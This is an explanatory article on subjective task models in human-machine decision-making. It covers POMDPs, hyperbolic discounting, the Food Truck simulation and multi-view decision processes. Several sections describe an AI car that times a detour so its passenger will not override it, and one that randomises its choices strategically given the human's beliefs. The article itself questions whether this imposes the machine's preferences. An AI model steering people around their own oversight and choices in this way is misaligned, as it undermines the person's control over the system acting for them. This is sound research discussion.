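# Why agents with the same reward function disagree: subjective task models in multi-agent systems

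## What a subjective task model is

A subjective task model is the description of a task that one agent uses to plan. It covers which states the world can be in, what each action is likely to do, how observations depend on the state, what the outcomes are worth, and how to add up that worth over time. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a person, robot or program. The idea belongs to the study of multi-agent systems, a field of artificial intelligence that deals with several decision-makers in one environment. It explains how two agents can value the same outcomes and still want to take different actions.

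Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, define the term "subjective task model" for a centaur, their name for a human and a machine that act on the world as one. The machine's job is to improve the human's decisions, and the human can refuse its help. The paper starts from computational rationality, a thesis in cognitive science that people who seem irrational are acting rationally given their own model of the task and their own limits. If that is right, the human may refuse help because the two model the task differently, even if they want the same thing. Identifying the difference requires writing both models down.

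### The task as a decision process

The standard way to write a task of this sort is as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has six parts, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). A small game illustrates each part. The player faces two doors, with a prize behind one and a tiger behind the other, and can open either door or listen for a growl. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) uses the same game.

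- S is the set of states: tiger on the left, tiger on the right.
- A is the set of actions: open left, open right, listen.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Listening leaves the tiger where it is.
- R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s: 10 for the prize, −100 for the tiger, −1 for listening.
- Ω is the set of observations: a growl from the left, a growl from the right.
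- O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. The player hears the growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, whatever came before.

The player cannot see the tiger and must plan with a belief, b, which is a probability distribution over the states. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′:

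b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum uses the transition probabilities to predict the next state from the old belief. The factor in front weights each state by how probable it makes the observation, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A player who starts with even odds and hears a growl from the left now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and after a second growl from the left, with probability about 0.97. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call the belief a sufficient statistic because it summarizes everything in the past that matters for the decision. But the formula uses both T and O, so two players with different values for either can hear the same growls and end up with different beliefs.

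A policy assigns an action to every belief. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) contrasts this with classical control theory, which typically makes one estimate of the state and then acts as if the estimate were certain. A POMDP policy can account for uncertainty and use an action to learn more, as the player does by listening early in the game.

Two functions measure how good a choice is. V(b) is the value of following the best policy from belief b onwards. Q(b, a) is the value of taking action a first, whatever its merits, and following the best policy after that. If rewards lose a fixed fraction of their weight with each step of delay, each function determines the other:

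Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + λ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′)

V(b) = maxₐ Q(b, a)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step it lies in the future. On the player's last move there are no future rewards, so only the first term of Q counts. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), and listening is worth −1. Opening is therefore better only when p exceeds 0.9. After one growl from the left, opening the right door is worth −6.5, so the player should listen. The information is useless on the last move, but listening avoids the tiger at a loss of only 1 point. After two growls from the left, opening the right door is worth about 6.7.

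### The rule for adding up rewards

R assigns a number to each step, but it does not determine whether ten points now are better than fifteen later, or whether a sure gain is better than a gamble with a higher average. Oliehoek and Amato explain in their textbook that a full statement of the problem therefore also needs an optimality criterion, which is the rule that combines the rewards into a single number to maximise.

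The most familiar criterion is the exponentially discounted sum, the expected value of Σₜ λᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t. Each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same fraction, no matter when the delay occurs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi work with this criterion and mention two other common ones, the undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps and the average reward per step.

The hyperbolically discounted sum gives a reward at step t the weight 1/(1 + γt), where γ sets how steep the discounting is. With γ = 1, postponing a reward from now to the next step halves its weight, while postponing it from step 9 to step 10 reduces its weight by only an eleventh. Çelikok and colleagues use this form for people because it fits experiments on delayed rewards well. Because the weights count from the present moment, the plan that is best today may no longer be best when the agent reaches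 its later steps. The recursive formula above works only if the agent continues to agree with its own plan, which a hyperbolic discounter may not do. V and Q keep their meaning but have to be computed another way.

A risk-averse criterion gives bad outcomes more than their proportional weight. For example, an agent might maximise its average return over the worst tenth of possible outcomes. After two growls from the left, this agent still believes there is a 3 per cent chance that the tiger is behind the right-hand door. If it opened that door, its average return over the worst tenth of outcomes would be about −23, so it listens again and loses 1. An agent with the same belief, odds and rewards that maximises expected return would open the door.

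### One objective model and its surrogates

Write M for a POMDP and OPT for an optimality criterion. Çelikok and colleagues then give two definitions:

objective task model = (M, OPT)

subjective task model of agent i = (Mᵢ, OPTᵢ)

The objective task model consists of the true POMDP and the criterion for which results count as good. Anyone who solved it exactly would know the best possible behaviour. In general nobody has it, including the machine's designer, so the human and the machine each plan with a different surrogate. "Objective" does not refer to the machine's view. In one simulation, Çelikok and colleagues give the machine the wrong model and the human the right one, and the machine learns to act better from the human's refusals.

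Since both surrogates stand in for the same objective model, they are "not arbitrarily different". Without some such restriction, an observer could explain any action by inventing a model under which it is best, and so would learn nothing from watching. The restriction shrinks the set of candidate models, which Çelikok and colleagues regard as both realistic and useful for computation. When the human and machine differ over transitions, Çelikok and colleagues limit how far the human's probabilities can diverge from the true ones for every state and action. A finite limit of this kind also excludes a human who gives probability zero to something that can happen. The restriction is still an assumption about people, and a newcomer who has badly misunderstood a piece of equipment may hold a model far from the objective one.

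The restriction is also easier to understand for M than for OPT. Transition probabilities are facts about the world, so evidence can make an agent's estimates of them more accurate. But no measurement shows that exponential discounting is correct and hyperbolic discounting is wrong. In a simulation, researchers simply choose the criterion for scoring the result, while outside a simulation someone has to defend that choice. Probably the best defence of exponential discounting is that people who discount hyperbolically often regret what they did.

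The definitions also allow agents' reward functions to differ, because R is one of the six parts of M. In the cases that Çelikok and colleagues analyse, however, the human and the machine have the same R. A disagreement requires this shared R. In a conflict of goals, agents rank the same course of events differently, even when they know it fully, because their reward functions differ.

### Where other formalisms put the difference

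Researchers had modelled several agents in one uncertain environment well before this. In a decentralised POMDP, the whole team has one set of transition probabilities, one observation function and one reward function, and only the observations are private. In *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) describe a planner that uses the full model to compute a joint policy in advance. Each agent then carries out its own part of the policy, knowing only what it has seen and done.

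*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Collaboration* (Oliehoek and Visser, 2010) illustrates this with firefighters and a row of burning houses. At each step, every firefighter picks a house and observes, with some chance of error, whether there are flames there. The team loses a point for each level of fire in each house. In the best three-step plan for two firefighters and three houses, one goes to the middle house. The other goes to the third and, if it sees no flames there, moves on to the first. Each firefighter may not know what the other has seen, but they agree on the plan because a single calculation produced both parts of it.

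Now suppose each firefighter owned one of the houses and cared only about that one. The result is a partially observable stochastic game, in which the agents still share a model of the world but each has its own reward function. There is no longer a single best joint policy. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, and Oliehoek and Visser note that there is no clear way to identify the best equilibrium.

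Suppose instead that both firefighters care equally about all the houses, but one thinks fire rarely spreads between houses. Neither formalism can represent this difference, because each contains only one transition function T, while the subjective view gives every agent its own.

| Formalism | Model of the world | Reward function | What counts as a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised POMDP | one for all agents; observations are private | one for all agents | the best joint policy |
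| Partially observable stochastic game | one for all agents; observations are private | one for each agent | an equilibrium |
| Subjective view | one for each agent | the same or different | the best policy for one agent, given its predictions of the others |

"Objective" and "subjective" have slightly different meanings in this older literature. Oliehoek and Visser use "objective" for the perspective of planning for all agents at once, and "subjective" for the perspective of planning for a single protagonist who predicts what the others will do.

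### Types and best responses

The subjective view took much of its present form in the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi first published in 2005. Agent i plans over states that include the possible models of agent j alongside the physical state of the world. The richest of these models is what they call a type:

θⱼ = (bⱼ, Aⱼ, Ωⱼ, Tⱼ, Oⱼ, Rⱼ, OCⱼ)

OCⱼ is j's optimality criterion, and the other symbols mean what they did above, but with j's own values. The type without the belief bⱼ is j's frame. The formalism therefore already allowed another agent to expect different effects from the same action, trust the same sensor to a different degree, or add up rewards by a different rule. It also separated an agent's current beliefs from the frame it uses to form beliefs and plans. A type is one agent's hypothesis about another, and the formalism did not include an objective task model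 that all types approximate.

Modeling other agents can lead to a regress, because agent j may have a model of i, which contains a model of j, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the regress at a finite depth. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the physical world, an agent at level 1 has beliefs about the world and about level-0 agents, and so on.

Oliehoek and Amato take a simpler approach in *Best Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Systems with State Uncertainty*. The protagonist, agent i, faces a stochastic game that includes only its own reward function. It needs a model of the other agent, j, made up of a set of internal states, a policy that maps those states to actions, and a rule for how the states change with experience. Agent j need not be rational, and its internal state could be a POMDP belief or a position in a fixed routine. Adding this internal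 state to the state of the world gives a larger POMDP, the best-response model. Standard POMDP methods apply to it, and an exact solution is i's best response to j. If i does not know T, O or j's policy, it can treat counts of how often one event followed another as a further hidden part of the state and learn as it acts.

Çelikok and colleagues design their machine this way. Its best-response model consists of the machine's subjective task model and a set of possible models of the human. The task models can be ordinary single-agent POMDPs because only one action is carried out at each step, either the machine's proposal or, if the human overrides it, the human's replacement. Two firefighters acting at the same time would each need a task model that includes joint actions.

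### The size of a disagreement

Let agent i have reached the belief bᵢ after some history of actions and observations, and let aⱼ be the action that is best under agent j's subjective task model after the same history. The two agents disagree, from i's side, if aⱼ is not among the best actions under i's own model. The size of the disagreement for i is

Vᵢ(bᵢ) − Qᵢ(bᵢ, aⱼ)

This is what i expects to lose, by its own model and criterion, if j's choice aⱼ is taken once and every later action is the one i thinks best. The loss is never negative, and it is zero when i thinks no other action is better than aⱼ. Çelikok and colleagues predict whether a human will override a machine's proposal by comparing this loss with the cost of overriding.

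A choice between two routes illustrates the measure. Two walkers need to cross a river, and both value arriving early at 10, arriving late at 6 and not arriving at 0. The bridge is a detour, so taking it always means arriving late. The ford gets them across early if the current is weak enough, and otherwise they don't arrive. The first walker thinks the ford is passable with probability 0.9, and the second thinks the probability is 0.4.

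For the first walker, the ford is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the bridge is worth 6. For the second, the ford is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the bridge is still worth 6. So they make opposite choices even though they have the same reward function. The first walker would lose 3 by taking the bridge, while the second would lose only 2 by taking the ford.

If the true probability is 0.7, the ford is worth 7, and the first walker has chosen correctly with a model that is off by 0.2. A third walker who estimates the probability at 0.55 is off by only 0.15 but wrongly chooses the bridge. A more accurate model does not guarantee a better decision, because the choice depends on whether the estimate is above or below 0.6.

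For the same reason, different models often produce no disagreement. Every walker whose estimate is above 0.6 takes the ford. Çelikok and colleagues rely on a more general result. When the underlying POMDPs are finite, the infinitely many subjective task models a person might have fall into finitely many groups, and all the models in a group lead to the same behaviour. This makes the search for a person's model manageable, but actions alone may never reveal which model in a group the person has.

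The walkers' figures of 3 and 2 are on the same scale because both walkers maximise the same kind of average. This may not hold when agents use different criteria. For example, losses measured by a hyperbolic discounter and an exponential discounter are in different units, even though both agents started with the same R.

With R fixed, aⱼ can still differ from the action i would choose for four reasons. The criterion can differ while the whole POMDP is the same. The transition probabilities can differ, as in the river example. The observation probabilities can differ, so that one agent treats a sensor reading as nearly conclusive and the other treats it as noise. The evidence can also differ: two agents with identical task models may have seen different things or started from different beliefs, since the six-part tuple does not include initial beliefs. In the first two cases, the agents agree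 about the situation they are in as long as both can see the state, but in the last two they may not.

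## A driver tempted by a doughnut shop: different optimality criteria

Two agents can have the same POMDP, know exactly where they are and still disagree about which way to drive. Çelikok and colleagues show this with Food Truck, a simulated grid town adapted from Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). A human riding in an autonomous car has asked it to drive to the nearest vegan restaurant. The town also has a noodle café and two identical doughnut shops, and the human likes vegan food best and noodles least. The car has the same reward function and the same map. Every move has a deterministic result, so neither agent has anything to learn about the town. They differ only in how they discount future rewards. The human weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + γt), and the car weights it by 0.95ᵗ.

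Çelikok and colleagues draw three routes on the map. The blue route is the shortest way to the vegan restaurant and the best by the machine's criterion, but it passes close to a doughnut shop. A human driving alone would take the red route, which starts along the blue one but ends at the doughnut shop. They set off for the vegan restaurant, confident that they can pass the doughnuts, but give in when the shop is close and regret it afterwards. The purple route turns off earlier, stays away from the shop and reaches the restaurant two steps later than the blue one.

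At the start of the trip, the human and the machine both plan to take the blue route rather than the red one. They disagree only once the car is near the shop.

### How the preference reverses

Suppose a doughnut is worth 5, a vegan meal is worth 10, and the car would reach the meal two steps later than the doughnut. These numbers are easier to follow by hand than the rewards in the simulation, where the vegan restaurant gives a reward of −10 on entry and 20 one step later. Let γ be 7.5, the value in the main runs that Çelikok and colleagues plot.

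When the doughnut is t steps away, the human's weight for the meal, divided by the weight for the doughnut, is

(1 + γt) / (1 + γ(t + 2))

Because the meal is worth twice as much as the doughnut, the human prefers the meal whenever this ratio is above 0.5.

| Steps to the doughnut | Doughnut's value to the human | Meal's value to the human | Ratio of weights, human | Ratio of weights, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
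| 11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

So the human prefers the meal until the car is two steps from the shop, and changes their mind on the last step. Economists and psychologists call this a preference reversal. The machine's ratio is 0.95², or about 0.90, at every distance, so its preference never changes.

Greater impatience alone would not produce the red route. A driver who discounted exponentially with a factor of 0.7 would have a ratio of 0.49 at every distance, and so would want the doughnut from the beginning and drive straight to it without changing plans. The reversal happens because the hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) credit Strotz (1955) with the general result that, among discount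 functions that always count from the present moment, only the exponential one is consistent over time.

The curve also has to be steep enough for the human to give in. With these rewards, a human who is one step from the shop gives in only if γ is above 1. At γ = 0.5, the ratio at that step is 0.6, so the human drives past.

Even with a steep hyperbolic discount curve, what a driver does also depends on whether they foresee the reversal in their preferences. A naive driver assumes that they will keep to their present plan. A sophisticated driver predicts the change and plans around it, and a resolute driver makes a plan at the start and sticks to it regardless of how they later feel. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that the naive, sophisticated and resolute policies are the same under exponential discounting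 but can be quite different under other criteria. The human on the red route is naive. A sophisticated one might have chosen the purple route without help, so the machine largely contributes the foresight that this human lacks.

### Proposing and overriding

The machine cannot simply drive the purple route, because the human can take the wheel at any moment. At each step, the human sees the machine's proposed action, but not its whole policy, and then allows or overrides that action.

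Overriding has a cost, c, which represents the human's reluctance to drive. The designer can also penalize the machine for each override. In a car, this discourages proposals that force the passenger to take control. Çelikok and colleagues mention that an autopilot might instead need a reward for provoking an override when the pilot's attention is slipping.

To work out when the human overrides, let b be the human's current belief, which in Food Truck is just the car's position, and let aₘ be the machine's proposal. Suppose for now that the human expects the machine to do exactly what they would do themselves from the next step on. If the human allows the proposal, aₘ happens and the human's own best plan follows. By definition, this is worth Qₕ(b, aₘ), where h marks the human's values. If the human overrides with some action a, the result is worth Qₕ(b, a) − c. When the cost is the same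 for every action, the best replacement is the action that the human thought best anyway, and overriding is worth Vₕ(b) − c. The human therefore overrides if and only if

Vₕ(b) − Qₕ(b, aₘ) > c

The left-hand side is the size of the disagreement from the human's perspective. If the cost depends on the state, its expected value under b replaces c. Costs can also vary between actions, but the rule then holds only if the variation never changes which replacement action is best. For example, if steering into the doughnut shop took much more effort than any other move, the human might settle for their second choice.

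With the illustrative rewards, this rule is enough to explain the purple route. One step from the doughnut shop, the car proposes to drive on. The human's best plan is worth 0.59 and driving on is worth 0.43, so driving on loses about 0.16. The human takes the wheel and gets a doughnut if c is 0.1, but lets the car drive on and gets the vegan meal if c is 0.2.

Now suppose the car proposes the detour three steps earlier, when the doughnut is four steps away and the meal is six. At this point the human still intends to have the meal, which is worth 10/46 (0.217) by the direct road and 10/61 (0.164) by the detour. The loss is about 0.053, so a human with a penalty of 0.1 for overriding the car allows the detour, although the same human would have overridden the car at the shop. As long as the detour stays far enough from the doughnuts, the car gets to the vegan restaurant. The detour works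 for penalties between about 0.05 and 0.16. If the penalty is smaller, the human won't accept even a two-step delay, and if it is larger, the car doesn't need the detour.

### The optimistic passenger

Çelikok and colleagues call a human who follows this rule a machine-optimistic human, because the derivation assumes that the human expects no further disagreements. They make this assumption because people can't be expected to have a perfect model of the machine, and because optimism is a very common shortcut. The human in Food Truck is also optimistic about themselves, since they expect their future self to keep to the plan.

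If the human did expect later disagreements, Qₕ would be the wrong value for both options. The human would have to predict what the machine would propose after each option, and count the losses from later overrides and unwanted steps. This could lead to more overrides. For example, suppose a detour has three steps, each of which looks like a loss of 0.15 to a human who loses 0.21 by overriding. The optimist allows all three and loses 0.45. Someone who foresaw all three steps, and thought one override would prevent further disagreements, would override at the first corner and lose 0.21.

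But it could also lead to fewer overrides. If the human thought the car would keep steering back towards the vegan restaurant, they would expect to incur the penalty for overriding it several times before getting to the doughnuts, and might give up at once. So it isn't clear which way the assumption distorts the results.

The assumption also becomes harder to believe the more often the two drive together. The simulated human begins each episode expecting agreement, no matter how often the car has turned off at the same corner, whereas a real passenger would presumably notice the pattern. Çelikok and colleagues leave modelling humans who adapt to the machine's behaviour to future work.

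### How the machine learns γ and the override cost

The machine starts out knowing the map, the rewards and its destination. It doesn't know γ or c, and it learns about them only from whether the human allows or overrides its proposals.

Çelikok and colleagues represent its uncertainty with 2000 candidate humans. They took 200 values of γ from a low range and 200 from a high range, and combined each with five override costs. For every candidate they computed Q in advance, using a method from Fedus and colleagues that builds hyperbolic values out of exponential ones. It depends on the identity

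1/(1 + γt) = ∫₀¹ w(λ) λᵗ dλ, with w(λ) = (1/γ) λ^(1/γ − 1)

A hyperbolic discounter's weights are an average of many exponential discounters' weights, and γ determines how much each of them counts. At γ = 7.5, about 91 per cent of the weight goes to discount factors below 0.5, which are extremely impatient, compared with 25 per cent at γ = 0.5. So it is enough to solve the task once for each λ on a grid and then average the answers using the weights for each γ.

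The identity is exact for the value of any single policy. Çelikok and colleagues apply it to optimal values, where it is exact only if one policy is best for every λ. No single policy is likely to be best in this town, because the doughnuts are the better choice when λ discounts the future steeply and the vegan meal is better when it discounts gently. The average can then exceed the value of any single policy. This needn't harm the inference if the simulated human chooses by the same averages, which seems likely, but that human would not be quite the hyperbolic discounter the formula describes.

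The machine can easily update its belief about the human, because each candidate model specifies whether the human would override a given proposal at a given position, and with which action. After each response, the machine drops the candidates inconsistent with it and rescales the probabilities of the rest. For any given γ, an override puts an upper limit on c, and an allowed proposal puts a lower limit on it.

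With the illustrative rewards, an override at the doughnut shop rules out everyone with a γ of 1 or less, since they would have driven past, and also a human with γ = 7.5 and a cost of 0.2. It doesn't rule out γ = 7.5 with a cost of 0.1 or γ = 3 with a cost of 0.2. The machine can't tell those two apart by proposing the detour either, because both would allow it, but it doesn't need to tell them apart to get to the restaurant.

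To choose a proposal, the machine uses Monte Carlo planning, which estimates how good an action is by simulating many futures. For each simulated drive, it picks one candidate at random, in proportion to its probability, and keeps that candidate as the passenger until the end. It uses the stored values to predict when the passenger will take the wheel, then compares the average results of its proposals. Because it keeps separate averages for each sequence of proposals and responses, a plan can include what to do after an override.

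Unguided simulation takes a very long time to reach the restaurant, so Çelikok and colleagues also have the planner score positions by their distance from it. They point out that this uses only information the machine already has. Still, it means the experiment tests whether the machine can learn about the passenger, but not whether it can learn what the passenger wants.

### What happened in the simulation

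Çelikok and colleagues ran the experiment with 19 random seeds. The route that the human and machine settled on depended on both unknowns:

| | Cost up to 0.2 | Cost from 0.21 to 0.4 | Cost of 0.4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ of 2.0 or more | red | purple | blue |
| γ of 0.5 or less | blue | blue | blue |

In the bottom row, the hyperbolic curve is so flat that the human and the machine agree completely and the human never overrides. The top row has the same pattern as the hand calculation. At low costs, the human overrides every time they disagree, including over the detour, and the machine learns that the doughnut shop is the only destination it can reach. At high costs, the human is too reluctant to interfere, and the car takes the shortest road. In the middle range, the machine tries the blue route in the first episodes and the human overrides it. After the update, the machine switches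 to the purple route, and the total reward rises sharply. The candidates come from the two ranges of γ in the table, so the results don't cover drivers whose γ falls between those ranges.

The human incurs the override cost immediately but discounts the food, so an override cost of 0.2 or 0.4 can decide what the human does even when the rewards are 10 and 20. At γ = 7.5, the human values a reward of 20 that is eight steps away at only 20/61, or about 0.33. The machine values the same reward at about 13, so the override cost is trivial on its scale.

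In the right-hand column, a passenger with a high override cost gets the best outcome because the machine happens to propose the best route. The same passenger would also accept bad proposals, and Çelikok and colleagues associate a very high override cost with over-reliance on automation.

The passenger in these experiments is a program that follows the override rule exactly, and its values of γ and c lie within the ranges the machine considers. So the results show that the method works if people behave like the model. Çelikok's doctoral thesis, *Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for AI Assistants* (2023), includes a user study, but for a different task, in which the machine learns a person's preferences from feedback. Its evidence on inferring biases comes from simulations and a theoretical result.

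There is independent evidence for the hyperbolic part of the model. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, an economics working paper, cites a large literature in which people discount money hyperbolically, but also cites doubts about whether choices over money measure time preference at all.

Other models of temptation also predict different driving. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) treats a person as two decision systems that have to compromise, and assumes that self-control takes effort. Its gridworld contains a doughnut and kale. If the first system is naive about what the person will do later, the person stays far away from the doughnut, and if it is sophisticated, they walk past exactly one step away. Such a person takes a detour unprompted, to save the effort of resisting. None of the 2000 naive candidates would take a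 detour for that reason, so a machine that considered only those candidates would probably misinterpret it.

Çelikok and colleagues are also inconsistent about the standard for judging the result. Their description of the framework says the objective criterion in this example is exponentially discounted, like the machine's. In the experiment, it is the undiscounted sum of rewards, while the machine discounts by 0.95 per step. The best route on this map is the same either way, but the difference makes the machine's criterion a surrogate too. If the vegan meal came fourteen steps after the doughnut, the machine would weight it by 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, relative to the doughnut. With the illustrative rewards, the machine would then choose the doughnut, while the objective criterion would still favour the meal.

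### Whether the doughnut is a mistake

One could object that a discount function is not a model of anything, since no measurement can show it to be wrong. The human at the doughnut shop has no false belief about the town or the food, and only cares more about the next few minutes than the machine does. On this view, the purple route keeps the human to the preferences they had when they set out, instead of those they would have had at the shop, and doesn't correct an error. Someone who takes this view might even call the case a conflict of goals, although the reward function is the same.

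Çelikok and colleagues treat the human's discounting as a bias because the human later regrets the doughnut. In their example, the human has also asked the machine for help with eating healthily. Oliehoek writes of helping the human "to pursue its true goals" in his announcement of the work, *AAMAS’22 paper* (2022). In *Artificial intelligence can offset human frailties, leading to better decisions*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, Çelikok describes time-inconsistency as a human weakness that AI can fix.

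Appealing to the driver's regret is reasonable, but the regret is only in the story, and the simulated human has none. The experiment would have given the same numbers if the human had enjoyed the doughnut and not regretted it. People can also regret being too strict with themselves, so a driver might not be glad that their car had quietly steered them past every doughnut shop for a year.

The request for help seems a better justification for the detour. At the start of the trip, the human ranks the vegan restaurant first by their own hyperbolic criterion, so the machine is carrying out a plan that the human had but couldn't keep. This justification doesn't require 0.95ᵗ to be the correct way to discount.

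This defence doesn't apply to every difference in discounting. The driver who discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.7 wants the doughnut from every distance, so there is no earlier plan for the machine to protect. A machine with a factor of 0.95 would disagree with that driver throughout the trip, and if it took a detour, it would be imposing its own discount factor on them.

A discount function could still be a model if it came from an agent's estimate of danger. Fedus and colleagues describe a 1998 result by Sozou in which an agent weights a future reward by the probability that it will survive to collect it. If the danger per unit of time is constant and known, the agent discounts exponentially. If the agent is unsure of the danger, and its belief about it follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), which is the hyperbolic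 curve. The human's criterion would then be a belief about risk, which experience could correct.

This could explain one of Çelikok's examples in the article, a person who prefers 10 dollars now to 20 dollars tomorrow, but prefers 20 dollars in 101 days to 10 dollars in 100 days. If the promise still holds after 100 days, it is probably reliable and one more day adds little risk, so both choices can belong to a single consistent plan.

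Uncertainty about the danger doesn't explain the red route so easily. An uncertain driver would learn from each safe step. By Bayes' rule, k falls to k/(1 + ks) after s safe steps, so a driver who began with k = 7.5 would have a k of about 0.1 after ten. One step from the doughnut shop, the ratio of the two destinations' weights would be 0.85, the same as at the start, and the driver would continue to the vegan restaurant. To end up with the doughnut, the driver has to return to the original k at every step, as if the drive so far had taught them nothing about the danger.

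## A driver who overestimates accidents: different transition models

A passenger may also take the wheel because they think the car is about to crash. In this case the passenger and the car have the same reward function and optimality criterion, and both can see the state of the road, but they assign different probabilities to what happens next. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies this case with the example of a driver who gives too much weight to rare events and overrides a car that would have driven better alone.

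### One reward function, two transition models

A multi-view decision process is a game in which a machine and a human share a set of states, a reward function and an exponential discount factor λ, but each has its own transition function, T₁ for the machine and T₂ for the human. At each step, both agents see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. They receive the same reward for the same events, but each predicts those events with its own transition function, so a plan can have a high expected return under one function and a low return under the other.

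Dimitrakakis and colleagues assume that T₁ is true. The machine commits to a policy at the start, and the human observes the policy and chooses the best response to it under T₂. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the machine as leader and the human as follower. Drivers don't see a car's policy before getting in, but Dimitrakakis and colleagues defend the assumption that the human observes it by treating the best response as the end point of a process in which the human gets used to the machine.

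A single stretch of highway with made-up numbers shows what the leader can do. The slow lane is always safe and gives a reward of 4. The fast lane gives 6 without an accident and −14 with one. The true probability of an accident is 0.05, so the fast lane gives 5 on average. The human thinks the probability is 0.2, so they expect an average of only 2. The human can override the car, which subtracts 1 from both agents' rewards.

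If the human had the true model, the car would take the fast lane and the pair would get 5, the jointly optimal value. A car that assumes the human shares its model also chooses the fast lane, but the human overrides it and the pair gets 4 − 1 = 3. A car that knows the human's model could choose the slow lane and get 4. It can do better by committing to choose at random, with the slow lane slightly more likely than the fast one. The human then expects just over 3 from leaving the car alone and exactly 3 from overriding, so they leave it alone, and the true average is just under 4.5.

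Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that this order always holds:

jointly optimal ≥ best achievable ≥ assuming agreement

The jointly optimal value comes first because the machine chooses the human's policy as well as its own. The best achievable value is at least as high as the value of assuming agreement, because a machine that knows T₂ could still choose the policy it would have chosen by assuming agreement. The car has to choose the slow lane slightly more than half the time because the paper assumes that, when several responses are equally good for the human, the human picks the one that is worst for the machine.

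### How much the disagreement can cost

The order alone doesn't show how large the gaps are. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that a machine that wrongly assumes agreement loses at most

2λ‖T₁ − T₂‖ / (1 − λ)²

compared with the jointly optimal value, if rewards lie between 0 and 1. To get ‖T₁ − T₂‖, take the two distributions over next states for a given state and pair of actions, add up the absolute differences, and use the largest total found anywhere. In the fast lane, the models differ by 0.15 on the accident and by 0.15 on its absence, which makes 0.3.

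The bound follows from comparing how the two models value the same pair of policies. Their disagreement about the next state can shift the expected return by at most ‖T₁ − T₂‖ times the largest possible return, 1/(1 − λ). With discounting, these shifts can add up over the equivalent of 1/(1 − λ) steps, so the models' values for any pair of policies differ by at most ε = λ‖T₁ − T₂‖/(1 − λ)². The factor of 2 arises because the human may overrate their actual response by ε and underrate the response the machine preferred by ε.

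With λ = 0.95, the discount factor in the paper's experiments, the multiplier is 2 × 0.95/0.05² = 760. The largest possible return is only 20, so the bound is uninformative once ‖T₁ − T₂‖ exceeds about 0.026, which corresponds to a difference of 1.3 percentage points in the probability of an accident. A more careful argument would halve the multiplier, because other states gain whatever probability one state loses, but that would only raise the limit to about 0.053.

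As with the walkers at the river, different models can lead to the same choice. A human who puts the accident probability at 0.14 still leaves the car alone, so the pair loses nothing even though the models differ by 0.18. Dimitrakakis and colleagues give a second bound that uses the difference between the human's actual response and the one the machine's plan calls for, instead of the difference between the models. This bound is zero when the two responses are the same.

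This second bound depends on the agent's influence. The paper defines influence in a given state as the most that changing the agent's action can change the distribution of the next state, again measured as a sum of absolute differences. It ranges from 0, if the agent's action makes no difference, to 2. The two models can give different values for it. For example, on a grid where a move reaches its target nine times in ten and otherwise goes to a random neighbouring square, an agent choosing its direction has a true influence of 1.8. A human who thinks half of all moves go to a random neighbouring square would put it at 1.0.

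The paper uses real and perceived influence to estimate how much the machine gains from knowing T₂. Suppose the machine plays the policy that assumes agreement, and the human responds in some way. If that response were fixed, the machine could switch to its own best reply to it and gain an amount Δ. But the human may change their response when the machine changes its policy. The machine therefore moves only part of the way, by playing a random mixture of the two policies. Let δ be the margin by which the human prefers their response to any other, D₁ the real size of the switch and D₂ its perceived size, each measured by the change in the policy times the influence. The share of the new policy that the machine can safely mix in is

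s = δ(1 − λ)² / (2λD₂)

and its guaranteed gain is Δ − (1 − s)λD₁/(1 − λ)². A change that the human considers unimportant has a small D₂ and so allows a large s.

The formula is hard to satisfy. With λ = 0.95, it allows a share of only about half a per cent for a human with a margin of 2 and a perceived change of 0.5. Another result in the paper implies that Δ can't exceed 380D₁, so at that share the guarantee is positive only if Δ is within about half a per cent of its maximum. In the published NIPS reviews of *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), two of the three reviewers complained that they couldn't tell how tight or informative the bounds were, and this arithmetic supports them. The bounds show which quantities matter, but they predict little about a car or a grid.

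### Promises that depend on the route

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP in which the agent can see the state, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state. Dimitrakakis and colleagues show that this can fail when the agents have different models. The leader's later plans affect what the follower does now, so the leader may want to act differently in the same state depending on how the agents reached it.

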